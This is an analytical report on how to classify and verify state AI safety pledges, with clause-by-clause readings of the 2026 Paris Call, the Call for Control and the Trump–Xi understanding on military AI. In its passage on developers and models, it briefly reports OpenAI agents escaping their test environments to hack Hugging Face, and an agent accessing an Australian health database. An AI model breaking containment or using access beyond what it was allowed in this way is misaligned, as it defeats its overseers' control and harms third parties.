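# Input, process and outcome commitments in state AI safety pledges

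## What states pledge, and the three forms a pledge can take

A state AI safety pledge is a public promise by a government, alone or with other governments, to do something or achieve a result that reduces harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A few pledges are legally binding, but most appear in summit declarations and joint statements, and a government that ignores these risks little more than embarrassment. A government may promise to fund a public laboratory that tests AI systems, to ensure that every powerful system undergoes certain tests before release, or to ensure that no system in the country can help someone build a biological weapon. Funding a laboratory does not guarantee that it will test anything, and dangerous systems can stay on the market even when all the promised tests are carried out.

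Many official statements about AI safety contain no pledge. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with the view that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". This statement doesn't require anyone to act, and no later event could show that a signatory had broken it. Further down, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, the same governments resolve "to continue research on frontier AI safety". This is a weak pledge, but it does commit them to an activity. Some promises about AI have little to do with safety. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling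 of AI technology. That promise concerns supply chains and does not address how AI systems behave.

States' AI safety pledges, nearly all voluntary, date back to November 2023, when 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Six months later in Seoul, 27 governments and the EU signed a ministerial statement, this time without China. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no specific commitment to regulate, as UNN reported in *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*. In September 2026, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It is non-binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier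 AI models* (2026). That month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

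### State, developer, model

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a developer is the company or laboratory that trains it. Most of these pledges concern frontier AI. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the Bletchley signatories used this term for any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), uses a narrower definition, "the most advanced AI models currently available". Brookings's examples in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) were ChatGPT 4, Claude and Llama, and the versions of that year are no longer at the frontier. The same wording in a pledge can therefore cover different systems from year to year, which a drafter may want. But under the narrower definition, older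 models can drop out of the pledge while they are still in use and still dangerous.

A state's AI safety pledge can affect safety only indirectly, through developers who shape but do not fully control how their models behave. At the Seoul summit, companies and governments made separate commitments. Sixteen technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Brookings, they agreed to publish their frameworks for measuring risk, set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not deploy models that exceed their own thresholds. The governments signed a different text, which Computer Weekly covered in *AI Seoul Summit*. They undertook to agree on shared risk thresholds, make their risk management frameworks work together, and promote credible external evaluations. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they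 would not release a model, while for countries, "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

If one of the sixteen companies releases a model that exceeds the company's own threshold, the company has broken its commitment, but no government has. A government is responsible for a company's conduct only if it undertook to secure that conduct. Governments can do this in several ways. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, including stronger transparency and safeguards in training. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, later fifteen. Both approaches give developers new things to do, but only the EU can point to a legal duty when a developer stops doing them.

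Things can go wrong between the state and the developer, or between the developer and its model. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government health statistics database. Because OpenAI is an American company, an Australian pledge about how developers behave would have had to apply across a border to cover the incident. In July 2026, a developer failed to control its models when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. In many pledges, states ask developers to run tests, but in this case the harm arose from a developer's tests.

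Governments assess models mainly through evaluations. A model evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards withstand attack. The Seoul statement includes all three in its criteria for assessing risk, along with foreseeable misuse and the setting in which the model is deployed. Several governments have set up an AI safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain launched the first in 2023 to "build public sector capability to conduct safety testing and research", according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. By the autumn of 2024, Brookings also listed institutes in the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. It noted that they were not regulators, and that the American institute had memoranda of understanding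 with Anthropic and OpenAI to work together on testing. Without a regulator's powers, an institute that finds a model dangerous has to rely on others to keep it off the market.

### Resources, procedures, results

A town that wants fewer fires can make three kinds of promise. It can promise to spend five million a year on the fire service, to inspect every school, restaurant and block of flats once a year, or to have fewer than forty fires a year. Anyone can look up the budget, but spending alone doesn't put out fires. The inspectors may make every visit on schedule and still miss a blocked exit. Residents care about the number of fires, but a dry summer can raise it even when the service has done everything right, and a wet one can lower it even when no inspections are done.

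State AI safety pledges take the same three forms. An input pledge is a promise of resources, meaning budget, staff or computing power. A process pledge is a promise to carry out a procedure, such as testing models or reporting incidents. An outcome pledge is a promise that a state of affairs will hold, and there are two kinds. In a risk-level pledge, the state promises to keep the probability or amount of harm below a stated level, as the town does with its forty fires. In a capability limit, it promises that no AI system within its reach will be able to do a stated thing. The town's nearest counterpart would be a promise that no building holds more than a set amount of petrol. This would be an outcome pledge because it concerns the condition of the town rather than the fire service's activities, and it would limit how bad a fire can get but not how many fires there are.

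The division comes from medicine. In *Evaluating the quality of medical care* (1966, reprinted in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2005), Avedis Donabedian reviewed how researchers had tried to judge doctors and hospitals, and sorted their methods by what they examined. He used "structure" to mean the setting of care, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, organisation and finance. "Process" is what doctors do with a patient, from taking the history to justifying the diagnosis and treatment. "Outcome" is recovery, restored function and survival.

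Development agencies use a longer version, the results chain, which has five links in the OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results*: inputs are money, people and materials; activities are the work done with them; outputs are the products of that work; outcomes are its short- and medium-term effects; and impacts are the higher-level effects that follow, intended or not. The definitions date from the OECD aid committee's work in 2002, and agencies have never applied them consistently, according to INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024).

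| Form of pledge | Town fire service | Medical care (Donabedian) | Aid project (OECD) | State AI safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | yearly budget | structure: facilities, equipment, staff | inputs | money, staff or computing power |
| Process | inspections | process: examination, diagnosis, treatment | activities and outputs | testing models, reporting incidents |
| Outcome | number of fires | outcome: recovery, function, survival | outcomes and impacts | a level of risk, or a limit on capabilities |

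Outputs, such as published test reports, are hard to classify because they are products of a procedure and also, in a sense, results. A pledge to publish a report belongs with process pledges, because a government can deliver the report by its own effort and publishing it does not establish whether anyone is safer. Donabedian saw the same difficulty in medicine. He thought it more correct to speak of an unbroken chain, in which each end is the means to a further end, and he classed the intermediate steps as process.

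The OECD bases its own distinction on control, holding that organisations have full control over inputs, activities and outputs but only partial control over outcomes. The distinction is less clear for AI pledges. A government controls its own institute's budget and largely controls what the institute's staff do. A private developer's in-house testing is also an activity, but the government controls it only as far as its laws or the developer's goodwill allow. When a process pledge depends on a developer's procedures, the state can therefore have almost as little control over it as over an outcome pledge.

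### Verifiability, comparability and risk link

People who draft or evaluate a pledge can judge its quality mostly by three properties.

Verifiability is how reliably and easily another party can tell whether the state kept its pledge. The check should come from another party because insiders may judge their own institution too favourably. One study in Donabedian's review asked people who worked in hospitals, or knew them well, to rate the care there. In 89 per cent of cases they rated it "very good", "excellent" or "outstanding", and almost nobody said "poor". Written records are better evidence than opinions, but they can also be badly wrong. In another case from the review, a hospital's pathologist had reported an overgrowth of tissue in 60 to 65 per cent of uterine samples, when the true figure was between five and eight per cent. An outsider who checked only that the tests had been done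 and recorded would have passed the hospital. Similarly, when a government reports a hundred model evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether the results are sound until someone competent repeats a few of them.

Two states' pledges are comparable if they can be measured on the same scale without misleading anyone. Two towns may each spend five million on their fire services even though one has ten times as many people. They may each carry out a thousand inspections, but an inspection may take ten minutes in one town and half a day in the other. Even the number of fires a town reports depends on whether it counts a smouldering bin. Comparability matters most when several states jointly make the same pledge, because each will want to know whether the others are doing as much as it is.

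The risk link is how much actual risk falls when a state keeps its pledge. For input and process pledges, this depends on everything that has to happen further down the chain. Outcome pledges can also have a weak risk link. A town that has forty fires a year and promises to stay below sixty can keep its pledge without doing anything or making anyone safer. The same would be true of a state that promised to keep AI risk below a level it was never going to reach.

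Together these properties suggest a trade-off, in which the things easiest to count may be furthest from the risk. Donabedian's assessment of his own categories supports this. Structure, he wrote, offers "fairly concrete and accessible information", but its relationship to process or outcome "is often not well established". Outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of care, but they can take decades to appear and depend on much besides the doctor, and a bad aggregate figure does not show where the fault lies. Judgments of process fall between the two. He thought them less stable and less final than measures of outcome, but sometimes more relevant to whether doctors practise medicine properly. The trade-off is likely to be stronger for states than for hospitals, because a researcher who studies hospitals picks the measure, whereas a government picks its own pledge and may well choose one that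 it can easily show it has kept. Such a pledge would be a proxy, something countable that stands in for what matters.

Even in medicine, however, more meaningful measures are not always harder to count. Donabedian's article describes death, an outcome, as among the easiest things to measure, whereas records of process in general practice were so poor that researchers had to watch the doctors at work. In AI, too, an input pledge could be hard to verify and an outcome pledge fairly easy. A government can relabel old spending as AI safety spending, and a limit on capability might be easy to check if the forbidden capability depends on something bulky and visible, such as a very large data centre.

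The trade-off is best treated as a hypothesis about how states behave. It would be weakened if outsiders could verify promised results about as easily as promised budgets, or if the amount of money states promised predicted well how far risk fell. The AI declarations since Bletchley are too recent, and mostly too vague, to settle the question alone. Treaties in other fields have a longer record, and some tried more than one form of pledge on the same problem.

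## Sorting the clauses of a pledge by form

To test whether that trade-off holds, or to judge a single government, a reader first has to know which form of pledge the government made. Most declarations mix several forms, sometimes within one sentence, so they have to be sorted clause by clause. For example, a government that promises to fund an AI safety institute and to test every frontier model before release has made an input pledge and a process pledge, and it can keep either one while breaking the other.

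### The procedure

1. Split the text so that each clause has one actor, or one group of actors, and one thing promised. Words about how to do that thing stay in the same clause. Sentences in which nobody is to act drop out.
2. For each clause, write down who must act, what they must do or what must be true, and by when.
3. Write down a fact that would show a breach.
4. Sort the clause by that fact. If the fact is missing money, staff or computing power, the clause is an input pledge. If it is an act that somebody failed to perform, the clause is a process pledge. If it is a state of affairs that does not hold, the clause is an outcome pledge. If no fact would show a breach, set the clause aside as uncheckable.

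Asking what would show that a government broke its pledge is a much stronger test than asking what would show that it kept it. A government that promised to "support international cooperation" can cite any conference it attended as evidence that it kept its word, but it could also have attended none without clearly breaking the promise.

The verb in a clause can suggest whether the clause is checkable, but it is not a reliable test. "Recognise", "affirm" and "support" usually introduce uncheckable clauses, yet a promise to support an institute with 50 million a year is a checkable input pledge. A commitment to deeper cooperation is uncheckable, even though "commit" sounds firm.

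The actor matters because declarations often contain instructions to people who have promised nothing. If several presidents call on companies to test their models but don't promise to make them do it, the clause is a demand, and no president can break it. Dates matter for a similar reason. Without a deadline, a government that has done nothing can say it still intends to act, and only an open refusal would clearly break the pledge. An undated clause is still an input, process or outcome commitment, but anyone judging the pledge should note that the date is missing.

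### Conduct and result

International lawyers have an older way of dividing promises, based on whether effort is a defence. A state under an obligation of result is in breach if it fails to bring about what it promised, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make a proper effort, and a bad result alone is not a breach. The usual measure is due diligence, the care that others can reasonably expect of a government with its knowledge and means.

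The International Court of Justice applied both ideas in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each member state to prepare, submit and maintain successive national plans for cutting emissions. The Court treated this as an obligation of result. States must also take domestic measures aimed at achieving what their plans set out, which the Court treated as an obligation of conduct. A state that submits no plan is therefore in breach, but a state that misses its own target may not be if it acted with due diligence. The Court set a demanding standard of diligence because of the gravity of the threat, and it expected more of states with greater means. It also held that a state cannot meet its duty to submit a plan by treating it as a mere formality.

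What lawyers call an obligation of result can be a process pledge. A promise to submit a plan is one example, because submitting a plan is an act. A government's promise to use its best efforts to keep AI risk below a stated level is also a process pledge, although the level makes it look like an outcome pledge. The government would breach it by omitting a measure that a careful government would have taken, which is a vague standard, and risk above the stated level would not show a breach.

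Drafters should be especially careful with "ensure", which sounds like a guarantee. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a state's duty to ensure that the seabed mining companies it sponsors follow the rules. It held that the state must do its utmost, but is not in breach merely because a company breaks the rules. A government that wants to promise more than effort should therefore state in the pledge that making an effort will not excuse a failure.

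### Means and ends, narrow and broad

The US National Academies' report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) is about rules for companies, such as pipeline operators, rather than promises by states. Its committee thought the usual labels, "prescriptive" and "performance-based", too loose. It sorted rules by whether they concern means or ends, and by whether they target one particular contributor to an accident (micro) or the overall risk (macro). With examples from AI, the grid looks like this:

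| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (micro) | run a stated biological-weapons test before release | no model can give working instructions for a stated pathogen |
| Broad (macro) | run a programme to find and manage all serious risks | keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below a stated level |

The two cells under "ends" match the two kinds of outcome pledge, a capability limit and a risk-level pledge. Under "means", the grid does not separate resources from procedures, so it cannot replace the sorting by facts, but it does help divide process pledges into narrow rules and broad duties. An inspector can establish fairly easily whether a developer followed a narrow rule, such as running a stated test. It takes judgment to tell whether a developer manages all its serious risks, because a programme of that kind, known as management-based regulation, can look complete on paper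 and change little in practice. However, a narrow rule covers only the dangers its drafter thought of.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Three governments published it, and their copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

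The three may have signed late, since the Canadian page describes the call as open to new endorsements. But the Dutch list may instead be a record of attendance, since the nine on it are exactly France and the eight states whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A smaller difference is that the Canadian copy leaves the word "verification" out of its sentence on urgent priorities, while the Dutch copy and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it. Holding Britain to the Paris Call would first require establishing whether Britain signed it, and which text.

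The table covers the clauses that apply to governments, alone or together with others, from the words "we commit today" onwards.

| Clause | Who must act | Fact that would show a breach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | governments, researchers, developers | no agreed framework exists | process, broad |
| Reinforce technical cooperation | all signatories | none | uncheckable |
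| Recognise the role of existing networks in making evaluations comparable | all signatories | none | uncheckable |
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | all signatories | a signatory withholds such findings | process, narrow |
| Create a shared public repository | all signatories | no repository exists | process, narrow |
| Affirm the principle of responsibility and accountability | all signatories | none | uncheckable |
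| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | all signatories | a developer ignores a standard and the government lets it | process, broad |
| Recognise the need for laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage | governments | none | uncheckable |
| Be "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" | governments, researchers, developers | none | uncheckable |
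| Recognise the value of stronger incident reporting | all signatories | none | uncheckable |
| Recognise the value of exploring a cooperation mechanism | all signatories | none | uncheckable |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | governments | an employee with a serious concern has no such channel | process, narrow |

That makes five process pledges and seven uncheckable clauses, with no input or outcome pledges. Six more clauses apply only to developers. In four, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, build in ways to shut a model down, and work on clear internal governance. In the other two, they only acknowledge or recognise something. No government promises to make developers do any of this beyond what a national standard already requires.

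Some of these decisions were close. The clause on information sharing has a strong verb, and a generous reader could count it as a sixth process pledge. It is classed here as uncheckable because it does not specify what anyone must share, with whom, or how soon, and the sentences that follow add only that signatories "recognize the value" of doing better. The compliance clause takes its content from standards outside the text, so its form depends on theirs. Most safety standards prescribe procedures, but if a national authority set a maximum level of risk instead, the clause would become an outcome pledge in that country.

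The promise to publish is easier to keep than it looks, because it covers only "our evaluations". A government that carries out none has nothing to publish, and each signatory apparently decides for itself which findings are sensitive. The whistleblower clause is the only checkable clause that depends on governments alone, so it is the best test of whether they intended to keep the pledge.

Press summaries are a poor basis for sorting clauses. ABC Color reported that policymakers committed to clarifying liability for large-scale harm and that the signatories will study a new cooperation mechanism. In the official text, they only recognised the need to clarify liability and the value of exploring such a mechanism. A reader relying on the newspaper would count at least two process pledges too many.

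The French group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The sorting supports this complaint in one respect, because none of the twelve clauses has a deadline. A government could therefore leave all five process pledges undone for years without a clear breach.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* lists endorsements from 18 other states and from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Nine of the 18 are European: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and Moldova. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye,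 Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22, according to Hindustan Times, although France hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later.

The operative sentences, as Asianet Newsable quotes them, contain six clauses.

| Demand | Addressed to | Fact that would show it unmet | Form, if a state had promised it |
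|---|---|---|---|
| Develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | companies | a company releases a model untested | process, broad |
| Develop and coordinate common standards | governments and regional organisations | no common standards exist | process, broad |
| Strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious incidents | governments and regional organisations | a government keeps a serious incident to itself | process, narrow |
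| Ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | governments and regional organisations | a region lacks the staff and equipment | input |
| Build on existing international mechanisms | UN member states | none | uncheckable |
| Explore creating an international institution | UN member states | nobody studies or discusses one | process, narrow |

On a strict reading, none of these clauses is a pledge. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, accurately describes the leaders as having "urged binding safety measures". Their demand for mandatory testing is far from a commitment because they addressed it to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. A legislature can, and many of the leaders who signed have a parliamentary majority.

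The signatories' own governments are among the governments and UN members they address. A journalist might reasonably embarrass a signatory that ignored its own advice, but it would not be fair to record this as a broken promise.

The text also contains one sentence that describes a result: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The first step of the procedure excludes it because no particular party has to bring that result about. To turn it into an outcome pledge, a drafter would have to name the state responsible for it and decide what would count as loss of control.

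### The Trump–Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. They and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The public account of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI comes from American officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the main points to CNBC the next day. Trump added vaguer remarks, which Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026).

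| Point | Whose account | Fact that would show a breach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are always involved in any military decision that AI makes | Bessent, to CNBC | AI makes a military decision with nobody involved | process, narrow |
| AI may not be autonomous in major military actions | Bessent, to CNBC | a force lets AI carry out a major action alone | process, narrow |
| Neither side launches a major military operation without a human being involved | Bessent, to CNBC | a force launches such an operation with nobody involved | process, narrow |
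| The two countries put "joint guardrails" in place | Trump, at a White House press conference | none | uncheckable |
| The two countries work together on "reasonable regulations" | Trump, to Fox News | none | uncheckable |

Bessent's three versions would allow different things, though he may have meant them all as the same promise. Suppose an officer orders an attack and an AI system then picks each target by itself. That would break the first version, which covers "any" military decision. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether picking targets counts as a major action. It would comply with the third, because a human was involved in the launch.

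Bessent also spoke of "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to Reuters in The Straits Times. A government that wanted to evade the pledge could claim that its targeting software was not intelligent enough to count as SI. And since all five points come from one side, a dispute over a breach would probably begin with disagreement about what the two men had agreed.

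The clauses of the three texts add up as follows.

| Text | Input | Process | Outcome | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, clauses that apply to governments | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Call for Control, demands only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Trump–Xi understanding | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

These numbers depend on how one splits the sentences, and the three process pledges in the last row could well be counted as one. The empty outcome column depends less on this choice, because none of the three texts contains an outcome pledge. The only clause about resources is a demand that names no sum. The counts also give every clause equal weight, though one promise to test every frontier model by a set date would matter more than a dozen promises to coordinate. A government that knows others will count its clauses can also easily add some.

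### Cases that could go either way

A compute cap limits how many calculations can go into training a model. It is an outcome pledge, because keeping it depends on a state of affairs: no model trained above the cap exists within the state's reach. Computing power is a resource, but a state that makes an input pledge promises to provide a resource for safety work, whereas a state that adopts a cap promises that nobody will use more than a set amount to train a model. The cap stands in for a limit on capability, and it can fail in that role because developers may find ways to build a dangerous model with less computing power than the cap allows.

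Thresholds cause the opposite mistake, making a process pledge look like a limit on capabilities. The institution proposed in the Call for Control would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". If no promise is broken when a model crosses the threshold, and the states only have to meet, the clause is a process pledge, and the breach would be a failure to call the meeting. It would be a capability limit only if the states also promised that no such model would exist, or that none would be in use.

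"A human must be involved" is a process pledge as Bessent described it, because it adds a step to each decision and is breached when a decision skips that step. A military could comply and still own weapons that are able to act alone. This matters in practice for the United States, whose secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Frudd. If the two governments had promised that none of their systems would be able to launch an attack without a person's authorisation, that would be a capability limit, and an inspector would have to examine the weapons as well as the chain of command. The process pledge also leaves open how much involvement is enough, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved in each of them.

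A pledge to found an AI safety institute is an input pledge. Although founding is an act, what the government delivers is an organisation with people and money, which Donabedian would have put under structure, and it would breach the pledge by failing to provide them. The same reasoning does not extend to the repository in the Paris Call, where the breach would be a failure to publish the files. If the government also promises what the institute will do, such as test each frontier model before release, that is a separate clause and a process pledge. If it promises neither a budget nor a task, it can keep its word by appointing a director, setting up a website and borrowing a little office space.

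## Writing and checking a pledge of money, staff or computing power

The joint declarations of autumn 2026 promised no money. Governments announce their AI safety spending at home, in budgets and on their institutes' websites, and each describes it differently.

| Institute | Funding as announced | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million per financial year | £66 million |
| United Kingdom, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | unclear |
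| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million |

The first figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which also reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* gives the Australian and Canadian figures and puts the British budget at A$120 million a year. That is about sixteen times the Australian average, a ratio also given in Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026). In the Australian institute's first year, when it had A$3.5 million, the ratio was 34 to one.

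AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the £120 million as additional but does not give the period it covers. The institute's annual budget would nearly triple if the money were for one year, but would rise by less than half if it were spread over four.

A promise to found an institute can leave its timing and budget open, as Australia's case shows. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, called the institute a commitment Australia had signed up to in Seoul in May 2024. The government announced the institute in November 2025, and when reporters asked Ayres about its budget, he left the answer to the treasurer and the finance minister.

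### What counts as AI safety

Britain's £120 million was part of a larger "AI security" package. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the package came to more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. A government that counts the whole package as safety spending can claim about three and a half times as much as one that counts only the institute. Much of the rest pays for using AI to protect the country, which may well be worthwhile because attackers use AI too, but does not make any AI model safer. For example, the new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

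The word "safe" in a budget heading also doesn't show that the money will fund safety work. In 2024 Australia set aside A$39.9 million to support the adoption of AI in "a safe and responsible manner", as iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported. More than half, A$21.6 million, was for a reshaped National AI Centre and an advisory board. A budget line can also keep the same or nearly the same name while the work it funds changes. When the UK government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in 2025, it added a team on criminal misuse.

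The hardest distinction to make is between safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the two are difficult to tell apart and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A drafter can reduce this difficulty, though not remove it, by listing in an annex the activities that count and requiring the government to publish its spending on each.

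Mixed projects need their own counting rule. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which began with £8.22 million of public money, brings together the AI institute, the intelligence agency GCHQ and several universities, according to Sims. NATO has a usable rule for projects that are both civilian and military: count the military part only if a government can account for it separately or estimate it. Joint funds also need a rule. The British institute leads a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* lists the Canadian institute, Anthropic and Amazon as partners. Britain and Canada should each count only what they paid in, because the same money would appear twice if both counted the full £15 million.

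### A sum or a share

A fixed sum is the easiest amount to check, though inflation erodes it unless the pledge states the year whose prices apply. A pledge set as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, keeps pace with prices and growth. But the share can rise without any new spending if GDP falls in a recession. The shares for AI safety are also awkwardly small, since £66 million is roughly 0.002 per cent of British GDP.

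The best-known proposal uses a share of AI research budgets instead. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Science* in May 2024, calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A public funder, such as a national research council, spends a state's money, so a government could adopt the proposal for its own research budget. It would have to pass a law to apply the proposal to a company's budget.

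The argument for pledging a share is that safety work then grows along with the work that creates the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. If money is divided in roughly the same way, a one-third share would mean at least a tenfold increase.

A government can raise the share of its AI research spending that goes to safety without doing more safety research. Suppose a state spends 90 million on AI research, including 10 million on safety, and pledges to raise safety's share to one-third. It could add 30 million for safety, which gives 40 out of 120. It could also cut its other AI research from 80 million to 20 million, which gives 10 out of 30. Or it could reclassify 20 million of existing work as safety, which gives 30 out of 90 and costs nothing. A share pledge therefore needs a minimum sum and a definition of AI research,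 which is no easier to write than a definition of safety.

No state appears to have adopted the one-third share. The British, Australian and Canadian commitments are all sums of money, and Gan, writing in November 2026, still describes the proposal as a call. His example of an actual pledge comes from a company, OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The words "to date" fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, one-fifth of today's stock would be only 1.25 per cent of the stock two years later. A state that intends to commit a share of each year's computing power should say so in the pledge.

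### Planned or spent, and since when

An appropriation is the money that a legislature allows a government to spend. The outturn is what the government actually spent, ideally as confirmed by an auditor. A new institute can easily underspend its appropriation because it needs time to hire people, so a pledge should be judged by the outturn. But audited accounts come out months after the year ends, so the pledge should also require the government to report the appropriation, which can give early warning of a shortfall.

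A government that pledges a total over several years can leave most of the spending to the end, perhaps to its successor. Australia's A$3.5 million was 12 per cent of its four-year total. Money spent early may also achieve more. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more of them. The model covers one laboratory's computing power during very fast progress, not a state's budget, but if something similar holds for states, a drafter should set a minimum for each year.

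A promise to double spending can add nothing to existing plans, depending on the baseline year. Australia's plan left A$26.4 million for the three years after the first, an average of A$8.8 million a year. If the government had promised in the first year to double the institute's spending, it could have kept that promise with money it had already announced. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists a further A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, so the doubling would also have looked permanent. Drafters should measure any promised increase from existing spending plans.

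A pledge can also include money that was already announced. Jones (2024) pointed out that Australia's A$39.9 million was not an entirely new investment, because the previous year's budget had already included money to extend the National AI Centre. techUK welcomed most of Britain's 2026 package but said it "repackages existing money for quantum". Neither government necessarily hid this, but readers would be misled if they took either total to be all new money.

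### People and chips

The British institute's "100+ technical staff" appears to be a headcount. A headcount treats a researcher who works two days a week, or one on loan from a university for six months, the same as a permanent employee. Full-time equivalents measure working time instead, so two half-time researchers count as one. A staff pledge should use full-time equivalents, averaged over the year, and count only filled posts. It should also list technical staff separately, because a government can hire administrators faster than people who can test a frontier model.

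The £1.5 billion of computing power in the British figures is the value of a national programme to which the institute has priority access. To know how much computing the institute itself does, an outsider would need the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The pledge also has to specify the type of chip, because chips differ greatly in speed. Chip-hours are a good unit to verify because, as Gan notes from earlier work, computing power is easy to detect and count. Cloud providers can even see whether a customer is training a model or only running one, but they cannot easily see whether the work is for safety.

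Putting a money value on computing time is much less reliable. A provider's list price may be well above what large customers pay, and further still above what the computing costs the provider. Such values can still get into the totals, as they did with Britain's biosecurity laboratory. The government is paying £100 million, and OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have committed £200 million in credits to spend on their own models. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* nevertheless says that £200 million "will be invested" in the laboratory. The credits may be useful, but they are not public money, so a state should not count them towards its own pledge.

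### A doubled budget

Suppose a state promises to double its AI safety budget from 20 million to 40 million, and a year later it reports exactly 40 million.

| Part of the new budget | Million |
|---|---|
| Last year's safety budget, continued | 20 |
| Cybersecurity research, previously under another heading | 12 |
| Computing time on a state-owned computer, at list price | 4 |
| New cash | 4 |
| Total | 40 |

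The state has doubled the figure but added only 4 million in cash. An outsider can find this out by asking for both years' spending under the same definition. Cash spending rose from 20 million to 24 million (20 per cent) without the cybersecurity research, and from 32 million to 36 million (12.5 per cent) with it. The increase is 4 million either way, so the two sides can agree on how much is new without settling whether cybersecurity research counts as AI safety.

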